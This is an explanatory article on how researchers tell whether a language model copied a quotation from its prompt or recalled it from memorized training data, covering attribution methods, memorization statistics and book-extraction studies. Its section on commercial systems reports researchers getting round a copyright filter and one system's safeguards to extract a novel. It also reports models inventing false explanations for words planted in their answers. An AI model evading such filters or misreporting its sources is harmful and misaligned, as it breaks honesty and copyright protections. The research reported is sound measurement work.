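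The researchers report its success as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The chance that a verdict on one document is right also depends on the threshold and on how common members are, so an AUC of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of being right.

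Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the new method's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Standard tests that use only the probability a model gives to the document's text reached 0.55 to 0.60. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, which learns from labeled examples while the probability tests do not. A fairer comparison is with a classifier that also learns from labels but sees only the activations for the document, without the paired runs. That classifier averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the full method, but it beat the full method on both Llama models.

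Yu and colleagues state explicitly that the method detects prior exposure to a document but does not identify the source of a particular output. A model may copy text from the prompt that it has also memorized, and a new document may contain phrases that the model memorized from other sources. A member label therefore shows only that recall was possible.

The method also may not have detected exposure. The main test set takes its members from copies of Wikipedia made before 20 March 2017 and its non-members from after 1 February 2018. That split made sense for older models, but the models in this study came out years later. Developers commonly train on recent copies of Wikipedia, so many of the supposed non-members were probably in the training data too, and the classifier may have learned to tell older articles from newer ones. The researchers checked for differences in subject by pairing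 each member with the most similar non-member, and the AUC moved by less than 0.06 on the three models they tried. But articles paired this way can still differ in date, as with one about a football club's 2015 season and one about its 2019 season.

On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.485 and 0.552. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's members and non-members coming from different collections, which confuses membership with document type. This explanation is strange, because a difference in document type should have made the groups easier to separate, even if for the wrong reason. A chance result would be expected if the groups were alike in both style and exposure, and would then suggest that the method's success elsewhere might be due to differences in date. But the method also worked on a set of book excerpts, with AUCs of 0.84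 to 0.97, so the question is still open, and a test on a model with published training data would help to settle it.

Even with perfect labels, a signal that researchers can read may not be one that the model uses. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues took a direction learned from questions about states and applied it to questions about countries, and vice versa. The direction distinguished confident from tentative wording almost perfectly, but swapping activations along it at any single layer barely changed the answers.

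### Removing the passage or changing a word

A more direct approach is to change the prompt and see what happens to the quotation. This doesn't require access to the model's activations, so anyone who can rerun the prompt can try it.

The first test is to remove the speech from the prompt and ask again, several times if the model samples its output. If the model no longer produces the sentence, the original answer depended on the pasted text. If it still does, the model can recite the sentence from memory. That result is likely for the Gettysburg Address, so it adds little information. It also doesn't show that the model recited the sentence the first time, because a passage in the context window can suppress recall even when it is irrelevant to the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study of six models that, in over 60% of such cases, disregarded the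 answer they had learned.

The second test makes the prompt differ from the training data by one word. Lincoln described a nation "conceived in Liberty". The tester changes "Liberty" to "Hope" in the pasted speech and asks the model for the sentence again.

| Change to the prompt | What comes out | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speech removed | Sentence missing or garbled | The original answer needed the pasted text |
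| Speech removed | Exact sentence | The model can recite it, but may have copied it before |
| "Liberty" changed to "Hope" | "conceived in Hope" | The model copied that word from the prompt |
| "Liberty" changed to "Hope" | "conceived in Liberty" | Memory supplied that word |

The last result may mean that the model produced the famous line with little regard to the pasted text, or that it recognized the wrong word and corrected it. Some models would mention the correction, but others might not. Either way, the answer is wrong for someone who asked for an exact quotation from the pasted document.

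Where the software reveals token probabilities, one can measure the effect instead of just looking at the winner. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, used the logarithm of a ratio:

Y = log [P(altered word | context) / P(original word | context)]

As an invented example, suppose that with the altered speech the model gives "Hope" a probability of 0.90 and "Liberty" 0.08, so Y is about 2.4. With the true speech, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.99, so Y is about −6.9. Changing one word in the prompt has raised Y by 9.3, which is a strong sign of copying. If "Liberty" had stayed at 0.90 after the change, Y would have remained negative, and memory would be the better explanation for that word.

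The result depends on the substitute and on the sentence around it. Farahani and Johansson asked ATLAS, a system that combines a search component with a language model, for the capital of Sweden. When the context said that Stockholm became the capital in 1634, ATLAS answered "Stockholm" with a probability of 0.84. When they replaced "Stockholm" with "Milan" in that context, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95. But when the context said that Milan became the capital of Italy, it answered "Stockholm", at 0.64. It answered "Milan", at 0.98, when the context said only that Milan became well known in Sweden, which doesn't answer the question.

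For quotations, a good substitute fits the grammar, is hard to guess and does not occur in a genuine variant of the text. Changing "on this continent" to "upon this continent" would be useless, because Lincoln used both wordings. An absurd substitute may lead the model to correct the text when it would otherwise have copied it.

Altering one word also shows little about where the rest of the sentence came from. A model can copy the opening from the prompt and continue from memory, because each word it writes becomes part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that the words already generated may be the correct explanation for the next one. After writing "Four score and seven years ago", for example, the model can continue with little help from the pasted speech. It therefore makes sense to alter several words, one per run, including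 some near the end.

A deeper objection is that the altered speech is a different prompt. A conflict may trigger processes that are inactive when the two sources agree, and the heads that changed roles after a slight change in conflict suggest that this does happen. If the model copies "Hope", it probably copied "Liberty" too, since the task and nearly all the text are the same, but even many altered runs give only indirect evidence about the original one. Revised documents avoid this problem because the conflict is already in the original prompt. If an assistant quotes the new dose from the new guideline, we can examine that quotation directly instead of inferring its source from an altered version.

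### Scoring every part of the prompt

Context attribution turns the removal test into a general method: it scores each part of a prompt by how much that part contributed to the output. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the context into segments such as sentences. It deletes random combinations of them and records how likely the model still is to give its original answer. Then it fits a simple formula to the results,

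score ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_k m_k

where m_i is 1 if segment i was present and 0 if it was not. The weight w_i is the segment's estimated contribution, and the method favors solutions in which most weights are zero.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares it with three other methods. AttriBoT (2024) approximates the effect of deleting one segment at a time. TracLLM (2025) adds a search that makes this practical for long contexts. TokenShapley (2025) averages each token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens.

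Later work has concentrated on cost. Let φ be the log-probability of the quotation given a prompt of n tokens, τ₁ to τₙ. The leave-one-out value of token i is the same quantity with that token missing:

φ(τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ₊₁, …, τₙ)

Computing all of these values for a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 evaluations. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate them all with a number of evaluations that grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. For a long enough prompt, this number doesn't depend on the prompt's length. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that the combined effect of weakening many tokens at once shrinks quickly as the number of tokens increases. The researchers found behavior consistent with this in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

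Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders see full token probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses recorded prompts and answers to learn which prompt sentences tend to go with which output sentences. The method finds likely sources from these associations, but doesn't test whether the answer would change if those sources were removed from the prompt.

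None of this solves the case of the pasted speech. Suppose the model gives the Gettysburg sentence a probability of 0.90 with the speech in the prompt and 0.80 without it. The log-probability drops by only 0.12. For a sentence from an unpublished letter, the probability might fall from 0.90 to one in a thousand trillion, a drop of 34. The letter gets a high score and the speech gets almost nothing, even though the model may have copied both sentences in exactly the same way. A high score therefore shows that the model needed the passage, but a low score could mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had memorized it.

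Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models, or training them further, on one collection of cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 questions, they then assembled a context with three passages from that collection and three from a collection they had held back. They adapted each attribution method to guess which passages the model had been trained on. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also tended to fall after the fine-tuning, as the calculation above predicts.

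The test is somewhat unfair because the methods were designed to measure the effect of a text, not to trace knowledge. Some labels may also be wrong, since the researchers controlled the fine-tuning but not the original training, which may have included some of the held-back documents. Better labels might raise the 52%, but they would not solve the basic problem that deleting a passage from the prompt leaves the memorized copy in the model.

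### Asking the model

The problem would be much simpler if the model could identify which source it used. In July 2026, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested an easier version of this ability in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapting a test that researchers use with people. "Reality monitoring" is the psychologists' term for distinguishing what one has perceived from what one has imagined.

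In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to invent a partner for it. In both cases, the model then had to say whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers used six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the question immediately. The models identified their own words every time, but their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 100% for some models to 47.9% for Gemma 3 12B in one condition. Errors came mainly from misreading, where a model failed to repeat the supplied word correctly and then said the word was its own. When a model repeated the word correctly, it usually got the source right too, but Gemma 3 12B was an exception. When the researchers spread the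 task over several turns of conversation, it misread far fewer words but gave the right source for only 53.5% of those it read correctly.

The second experiment was harder because the models worked through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Accuracy fell to 66% for supplied words and to 48% for the models' own, which is no better than guessing. Misreading no longer explained most of the errors. Without feedback, the models gave the right source for 79% of the supplied words they had read correctly and 68% of those they had misread. Their confidence also no longer indicated whether an answer was correct, as they were about equally confident when right and when wrong.

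All six models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may do much better. But the task is also much easier than telling whether a token came from an attention head or from the weights, which a conversation doesn't record. Here the conversation contained the answer to every question, so a model could in principle look back and check who had written the word.

When the true explanation is hidden from them, models may give one that merely fits the conversation. In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced the word "the" in a model's answer while it was writing. Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word "doormat" in its sentence about the alphabet to a typing error by the user. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for "rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week, although the mistake wasn't its own. These two examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

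The same thing could happen, less visibly, with the Gettysburg Address. If a user pastes in the speech and later asks a chatbot where it got a sentence it quoted, the chatbot can find the sentence in its context window and reply that it came from the pasted text. The user can confirm that the sentence is there, but the chatbot could easily give the same reply if it had recited the sentence from memory.

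## Books recited by Llama 3.1 70B

Given a short opening from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B can write out the rest of the novel almost word for word. Meta has published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can check this. Unlike the pasted Gettysburg Address, the later chapters weren't in the prompt, so the model can't have copied them from it. A 300-page match is also too long to be luck.

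Llama 3.1 70B can recite few books in full. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured memorization of 200 books from Books3, a collection that developers commonly used for training. The amount varied enormously from book to book and from model to model. Most quotations are far shorter than a novel, and a model could write a single sentence word for word without having memorized it, so a researcher has to work out how likely that is.

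### From exact matches to probabilities

Carlini and colleagues published the first extraction study of a large language model in 2021, according to the history in Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues. Carlini's team had to filter out many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which a model will continue whether or not it has memorized a particular list. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues measured memorization with what is now the standard test, giving a model the opening of a training passage to complete. The same year, Nasr and colleagues carried out the first large-scale extraction from a commercial system, ChatGPT. They didn't know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of texts that OpenAI had probably used.

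The standard test takes 100 tokens from the training data. The model receives the first 50 as a prefix, continues by greedy decoding, and passes if it produces the 50-token suffix exactly. AI companies also use this test in the reports they publish with new models. The test takes little compute, but it only gives a pass or fail result, and a fail can be misleading.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, fails the standard test on one passage because greedy decoding produces a slightly different continuation. But the model assigns Fitzgerald's exact words a probability of 0.1431, so sampling would produce them about one time in seven.

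Probabilistic extraction, which Hayes and colleagues introduced in 2025, produces that number without sampling any text. The software feeds the model the prefix and the true suffix together, reads off the probability the model gave each suffix token, and multiplies these to get the generation probability. This takes one pass through the model. The researchers usually assume that the model samples from only its 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a single suffix token outside that group makes the probability of the whole suffix exactly zero.

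Requiring an exact match is too strict if the model has learned a passage with one word changed. For the *Gatsby* passage, two slightly altered versions have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. Adding the exact version brings the total to 0.358, so the model writes the passage exactly or almost exactly more than a third of the time. A misquoted line can therefore be good evidence of memorization.

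The total probability of all near-verbatim texts is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token suffix by at most two replaced tokens. Sampling doesn't help much, since a reliable estimate for a passage with a total probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples. The researchers instead use beam search, which extends 20 partial continuations one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones. The near-verbatim texts it finds give a minimum for the total, and the search takes about as much computation as 20 samples. For Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, counting near-verbatim text raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

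### How high the probability has to be

Those shares count every passage with a probability of at least 0.001. That cutoff is cautious for 50 tokens but useless for detecting memorization of a short phrase. After "the President of", any competent model will give "the United States" a probability far higher than 0.001, whatever it has memorized.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set the cutoff for memorization by scoring texts that the model can't have seen. The score is normally the generation probability, and the passage under test must score higher than nearly all of these controls. The controls must come from the same kind of source as the passage, have the same length and format, and go through exactly the same prompts and scoring.

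The result is a conformal p-value, which depends only on how the passage ranks among the controls. For a passage s and N controls,

p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

In an invented example, a researcher tests a sentence from a 2015 newspaper article against 99 control sentences of the same length, taken from articles that the same newspaper published after the model's training ended. The six highest control scores are 0.30, 0.08, 0.02, 0.009, 0.004 and 0.001, and the 2015 sentence scores 0.006. Four controls score at least that high, so p̂ is (1 + 4)/100, or 0.05.

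If the researcher accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the sentence just passes. For a false-positive rate α, the threshold is the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. Here K is 5 and the threshold is 0.004. A sentence that scored exactly 0.004 would fail, because five controls would score at least as high and p̂ would be 0.06.

If the model had never seen the 2015 sentence, the sentence's score would be one more draw from the same pool as the other 99. It would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds however the scores are distributed, but not if the controls differ from the sentence in some way that affects the score.

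The number of controls limits how strong the claim can be. With 99 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would require 999 controls. The false-positive rate is also an average over the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest of 99 control scores, the average rate is 1%, but about one set of controls in twenty produces a true rate above 3%, according to the formula Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues give for the rate's spread.

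A p-value of 0.01 means that a sentence the model never saw would do this well on the test about 1% of the time, not that the model has memorized the sentence with 99% probability. If a newspaper tests 1,000 sentences that the model never saw, about ten will pass at the 1% level, and a lawyer who presents only those ten will present only false positives. For 5,000 passages, holding the chance of even one false claim to 0.1% by brute force would take about five million controls. Anyone who reports a p-value for one quotation should therefore also report how many others they tried.

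### Ten tokens against fifty

The Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B shows how much a quotation's length matters. The researchers drew 5,000 passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024.

| Measurement | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
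| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members that pass, minus the 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor set by the controls doesn't show which members the model merely predicted, and the model may have memorized some of the predictable ones too.

The false-positive rate is fixed in the lower half of the table. At a rate of 0.1%, a ten-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to pass, which is an average of about 0.995 per token. A 50-token suffix needs an average of only about 0.79 per token, because unseen text almost never averages that much over 50 tokens. More of the long suffixes therefore pass, although the model reproduces them far less often.

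When the test was only one token long, greedy decoding predicted the token correctly for 65% of members and 58% of controls, so a correct prediction is very weak evidence of membership. When the researchers tested every length from 1 to 50 at the same false-positive rate, the share of members that passed rose from about 0.5% to about 2.7%.

### A hockey player and a basketball player

A model told to repeat a sentence will usually do so, which would make every sentence "extractable". Carlini and colleagues noted this problem in a footnote in 2021 and avoided it by using only short prefixes. Matched controls make that restriction unnecessary. "Repeat after me" prompts work equally well on unseen text, as the OLMo 2 experiment confirmed, so the control scores rise along with the others and no text passes the test.

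The Gretzky line is a less obvious case. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed calling a text memorized if a computer search can find a prompt that has fewer tokens than the text and makes the model produce it. They reasoned that a short prompt can't carry all the information in the text, so the rest must come from the weights. But the weights also contain a general knowledge of English, which may be enough to supply the rest.

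Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran this search on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for Gretzky's 17-token quotation and a 22-token prompt for Jalen Brunson's 23-token remark from 2026. The original criterion therefore counts Brunson's remark as memorized, although he made it years after the model's training ended.

They had to change the definition of success to get these results. The original software reported success 11 times in 16 runs for prompts that then failed to produce the text. They instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. Even then, the probability of the exact Gretzky line could be as low as 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, and that of Brunson's as low as 0.9²³, or about 9%.

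Only the prompt for Brunson's remark shares words with its target, so a penalty for shared words, which the researchers suggest but didn't test, might disqualify that remark but not Gretzky's. One counterexample is enough to refute the criterion as it stands, but we can't judge the Gretzky line from it, because with a single control the smallest possible p-value is 1/2.

A proper test might run the same search on 99 remarks of about the same length that athletes made after the training cutoff. If Gretzky's line needed a clearly shorter prompt than nearly all of them, that would support memorization. A line that famous would probably pass, but the published experiment doesn't establish whether the model memorized it.

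Schwarzschild and colleagues ran their own controls with random token strings and with sentences from recent Associated Press articles, and their search never succeeded on either. But they ran these controls only on Pythia models, while their main results came from Llama 2 and another model. News sentences are also a poor match for famous one-liners, which tend to be short and balanced and are probably easier to predict.

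### Pairing each book with a later one

Whole books need a different method because the conformal test requires that an unseen passage be equally likely to take any rank among the controls. The passages of one book are not sampled from a larger population, and neighboring passages share most of their words.

The researchers instead took a census of four books that were in Llama 3.1's training data, and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They slid a window along each book, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and computed the probability of every suffix. The highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten, became the threshold for the earlier one. They then counted a character of the earlier book as memorized if at least one suffix containing it scored above the threshold. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

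| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share memorized | Share at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

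The thresholds are stricter than they look, because a probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 0.38 per token. More than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in 50-token passages that reach that average, but no 50-token passage of the new prose Dan Brown wrote for *The Secret of Secrets* does.

This comparison has no false-positive rate. The threshold is the highest score in one book, and another late novel by Brown might have contained a more predictable passage. The last column of the table partly addresses this, since most of the memorized text still passes a threshold 100,000 times higher.

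The researchers also removed quotations of older texts from the later book in each pair but left them in the earlier one. If *The Da Vinci Code* quotes something famous, the model may have learned it elsewhere, but the census would still count it as part of the novel. That matters little for a figure like 68.5%, but it could matter a lot for a single quotation. Before concluding that a model learned a line from a certain book, one should check where else the line appears.

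### Memorized text that almost never comes out

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ clears the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, yet the model will practically never write it after that prefix. If the probability of a passage is p on each attempt, the probability that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

(1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts miss. For the *Gatsby* passage, where p is 0.1431, the chance of producing it at least once is 1 − 0.8569¹⁰, or about 79%, in ten attempts and about 95% in 20. At p = 0.001, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 attempts. For small p, the number needed is roughly 3/p, so 100,000 attempts are enough only if p is at least about 0.00003. At p = 10⁻²¹, it would take 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

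Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractably memorized" for text that passes the threshold and has a 95% chance of being generated within a realistic number of attempts, which they set at 100,000 for illustration. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim from Llama 3.1 70B, and 18.7% is extractable with up to five token changes, so most of the 68.5% is memorized but not extractable.

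Whether memorized text counts as extractable depends on the extraction method. For about 2% of the book, beam search recovered text that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. This distinction may also matter in court, since Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find that a model contains a copy only where extraction is straightforward.

Suppose a chatbot quotes a sentence from the novel, and the test gives that sentence a probability of 10⁻²⁰, just above the threshold. This doesn't show that the chatbot recited the sentence from memory, because a probability that low can't explain why the sentence appeared in an actual answer. Something in the prompt must have made it far more likely, and the most ordinary explanation is that the sentence was in the context window.

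The same formula can also mislead in the other direction, because enough attempts will produce a short phrase by chance. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the study that counted five-word matches, generated 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book. For a book with 300 excerpts, as Cooper points out, that makes 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book itself. If a common five-word phrase has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in any one output, it has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of them. If it does appear, every place where the book uses the phrase counts as memorized.

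In the census, the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model produces within 100,000 attempts are at least ten quadrillion times as probable as the most predictable passage of *The Secret of Secrets*, a newer book. Random typing would not favor the older book, so this gap is a good reply to people who dismiss extraction studies by comparing the model to a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually produce Shakespeare.

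### When the controls are wrong

If the controls in a matched comparison are harder to predict than the passage under test, the threshold is too low and unseen text will pass too often. For example, testing Gretzky's line against sentences from tax law could seem to show memorization, but the result would be meaningless. Controls that are easier to predict than the passage have the opposite effect.

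The threshold is too high if some controls were in the training data, which can happen because new books quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has surely memorized. One such passage could push the threshold close to 1 and eliminate nearly all the evidence about *The Hunger Games*. The researchers had an AI system trace the high-scoring passages to earlier sources, and a person confirmed each match before removing the passage.

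Even a few such passages can change a result. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the cutoff. Under the strictest possible test, removing them raised the share of 50-token suffixes classed as memorized by OLMo 2 32B from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Cleaning the controls is also risky, because removing high-scoring ones lowers the threshold. Each removal therefore needs a reason other than the score, such as a documented earlier source. It isn't enough that a control looked familiar, and an opponent in a lawsuit would be right to ask for the list of removals.

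Some famous texts have no good controls because the writer is dead and can't produce new work for comparison, as with Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories and Lincoln's speeches. Researchers can still compare the Gettysburg Address with modern speeches or with unseen English prose in general, but the conclusion is weaker. Such a comparison can show that Lincoln's words are much more predictable to the model than that kind of prose, but part of the difference could come from his style. The effect of style hardly matters when a model recites a text from beginning to end, but it might determine whether a six-word phrase counts as memorized.

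A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, because the test limits how often researchers claim memorization falsely but not how much they miss. *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in Llama's training data, yet only one of its thousands of overlapping passages cleared the threshold. The model may have learned little from the book, or a different prompt might bring more of it out. A low count therefore doesn't prove that Meta never used a book.

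Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues dispute studies reporting that models completed text verbatim without having trained on it. They argue that near-copies of the text remained in the training data.

### Asking commercial systems for a book

Users of an ordinary chatbot can't make these calculations because they can't see the probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues had to rely on output alone. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on thirteen books. They gave each system the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more.

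Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, although a filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some early Gemini runs and the researchers adjusted their approach to avoid it. In the best runs, the researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini for about $2.44 and 70.3% from Grok for about $8.16. Another of the four systems produced even more of the book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards.

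Without probabilities, the evidence for memorization has to be the length of the matching passages, which software measured under strict rules. It first found runs of identical words that appeared in the same order in the book and the output. It joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded anything under 20 words. Then it joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded anything under 100. Only the matching words counted towards the total. The longest remaining passage had 9,070 words for Gemini and 6,337 for Grok. The prompt had supplied only the opening, and a model could not plausibly produce thousands of words of an existing novel in order through luck or fluency.

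The researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after training had ended for all four systems. None of them could continue even its opening. This was expected, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from Books3. Harry Potter differs from both novels in the amount of matching text.

When GPT-4.1 tried to reproduce the opening scene of *A Game of Thrones*, none of its text counted as extracted. It kept the characters and the plot but changed the wording. Where the novel has "a pale shape moving through the trees", GPT-4.1 wrote "a pale shape, slipping between the trunks". Someone who had read the book years ago might well have accepted the passage as a quotation.

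*Harry Potter* is an extreme case, since most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the run that recovered the most. For Gemini, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed how much of the same book they recovered.

The companies learned of the results on 9 September 2025, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the researchers checked again three months later. All four models are now old. Their successors may have different training data and filters, so the 2025 figures can't be assumed to apply to them. A company could reduce the recovered share to zero by improving its filter, without removing any text from the model's weights.

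## Sentences a model completes after they are removed from its training data

Deleting a text from the training data and retraining the model from scratch should be more thorough than filtering the model's output. It also tests whether an exact completion proves that a text was in the training data. If the retrained model still completes the deleted text exactly, an exact completion alone can't prove this.

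In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models built like OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the passages for which greedy decoding produced the next 25 tokens exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages this way. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data, trained a new model of the same size from scratch, and gave it the same openings. It still completed 40% of the passages word for word.

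### How many tokens in a row make a copy

The deletion removed only about 0.05% of the training tokens and left in any text that differed from a passage by even one token. Researchers often use a looser rule based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Under the definition Liu and colleagues adopted, a text is a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with any training document. A 50-token passage therefore needs an exact copy in the training data to be a member when n is 50, but only a partial match when n is smaller.

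Whether a sentence counts as being in the training data can depend on n, the number of consecutive tokens it must share with that data. Lincoln's "our fathers brought forth on this continent a new nation" and the version with "upon" share at most five consecutive words. If we count words instead of tokens and train a model on only one version, the other counts as in its training data when n is 5, but not when n is 6.

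The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared an n-gram with one of the passages. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| n | Training text left after filtering | Passages the retrained model completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
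| 5 | 69.1% | 1.1% |

A near-copy of a 50-token passage can get past the exact filter with one changed token. It needs two well-spaced changes to get past the filter at n = 20, five at n = 10 and ten at n = 5. But five-token phrases such as "at the end of the" are common, so the strictest filter deleted nearly a third of the training text, most of it surely unrelated to the passages. Some of the last drop in the table may be due to the smaller training set.

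No value of n is obviously right, and developers have chosen different ones. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta checked Llama 3's training data for test questions by looking for overlaps of 8 tokens, while OpenAI looked for overlaps of 50 characters with GPT-4.

Model size made little difference. The largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, completed 40.7% of its passages after exact deletion and 1.0% after the strictest filter. The evidence on longer passages is weaker because the paper's table for 100-token passages probably contains a copying error. It lists exactly the same four percentages as for 50-token passages, although the passages and the filters differ.

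### The passages that survived

For each filter, Liu and colleagues printed about 20 randomly chosen sentences that the model still completed after they were removed from its training data. After exact deletion, most of these sentences are website boilerplate, and a few are widely copied definitions, such as one of dyslexia.

The researchers also searched the remaining data for close matches to some of the sentences the model could still complete. One of these sentences was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a jury trial. One copy lacked the comma after "prosecutions", and another had an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public". The retrained model evidently memorized the amendment from versions like these. An exact-match rule classes the passage as unseen, but a rule that allows a few changes classes it as memorized, which is closer to what most people want to know.

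The retrained model still completed the clause that makes the Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land", even after the 20-token filter. Many web pages probably modernize the clause's eighteenth-century capitals, which usually changes the tokens, so the filter could miss those copies.

A model can complete boilerplate by combining memorized text with text retrieved from the prompt. Pages on HouseOfNames, a genealogy site, repeat the same questions about where a family comes from and what its coat of arms looks like, with little changed but the name. When the retrained model completed the deleted page for the Irish McSweeney family, it could have memorized the questions from other families' pages and copied "McSweeney" from the prompt, without having seen the two together in training.

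Most of the sequences that survived the stricter filters follow a pattern. Those left at n = 5 include the ten times table and a heading that repeats "HISTORY CRIME AND PUNISHMENT" over and over. These are lucky reconstructions, because anyone who recognizes the pattern can continue it.

The alphabet and a list of US presidents are harder to classify. Given George Washington's term of office and the start of John Adams's, the model added Thomas Jefferson and James Madison with the correct years. No rule generates those names and dates, so the model must have learned them, but it could have learned them from ordinary prose about the presidents. It memorized the facts and happened to reconstruct the wording of this list.

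Among the removed sentences that models still completed, Liu and colleagues found none that involved more than rebuilding similar text or continuing a recognizable pattern. However, they searched the training data for similar passages for only six of these sentences, and they counted passages as similar even when up to 19 of 50 tokens differed. The result still supports treating a long, distinctive completion as evidence of memorization, because no model produced an original sentence of ordinary prose that happened to match the removed text. But these models are tiny by current standards, and models that predict text better should produce more accidental matches.

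### The same test on OLMo

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion test while training a new version of the open model OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens. They found 1,000 passages that the original OLMo completed after 90,000 training steps, and replaced every training sequence that contained one of them. The same training run included nine other experiments, and they checked that none of these put a passage back. The new model completed 74.4% of the passages.

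The two examples printed in the paper are the opening of the Apache software license and an advertisement for the genealogy site Ancestry. Both appear on the web in many slightly different forms. The new OLMo was also trained on about six times as much text as the models in the original experiment, so its training data probably included more near-copies, which may explain the higher rate.

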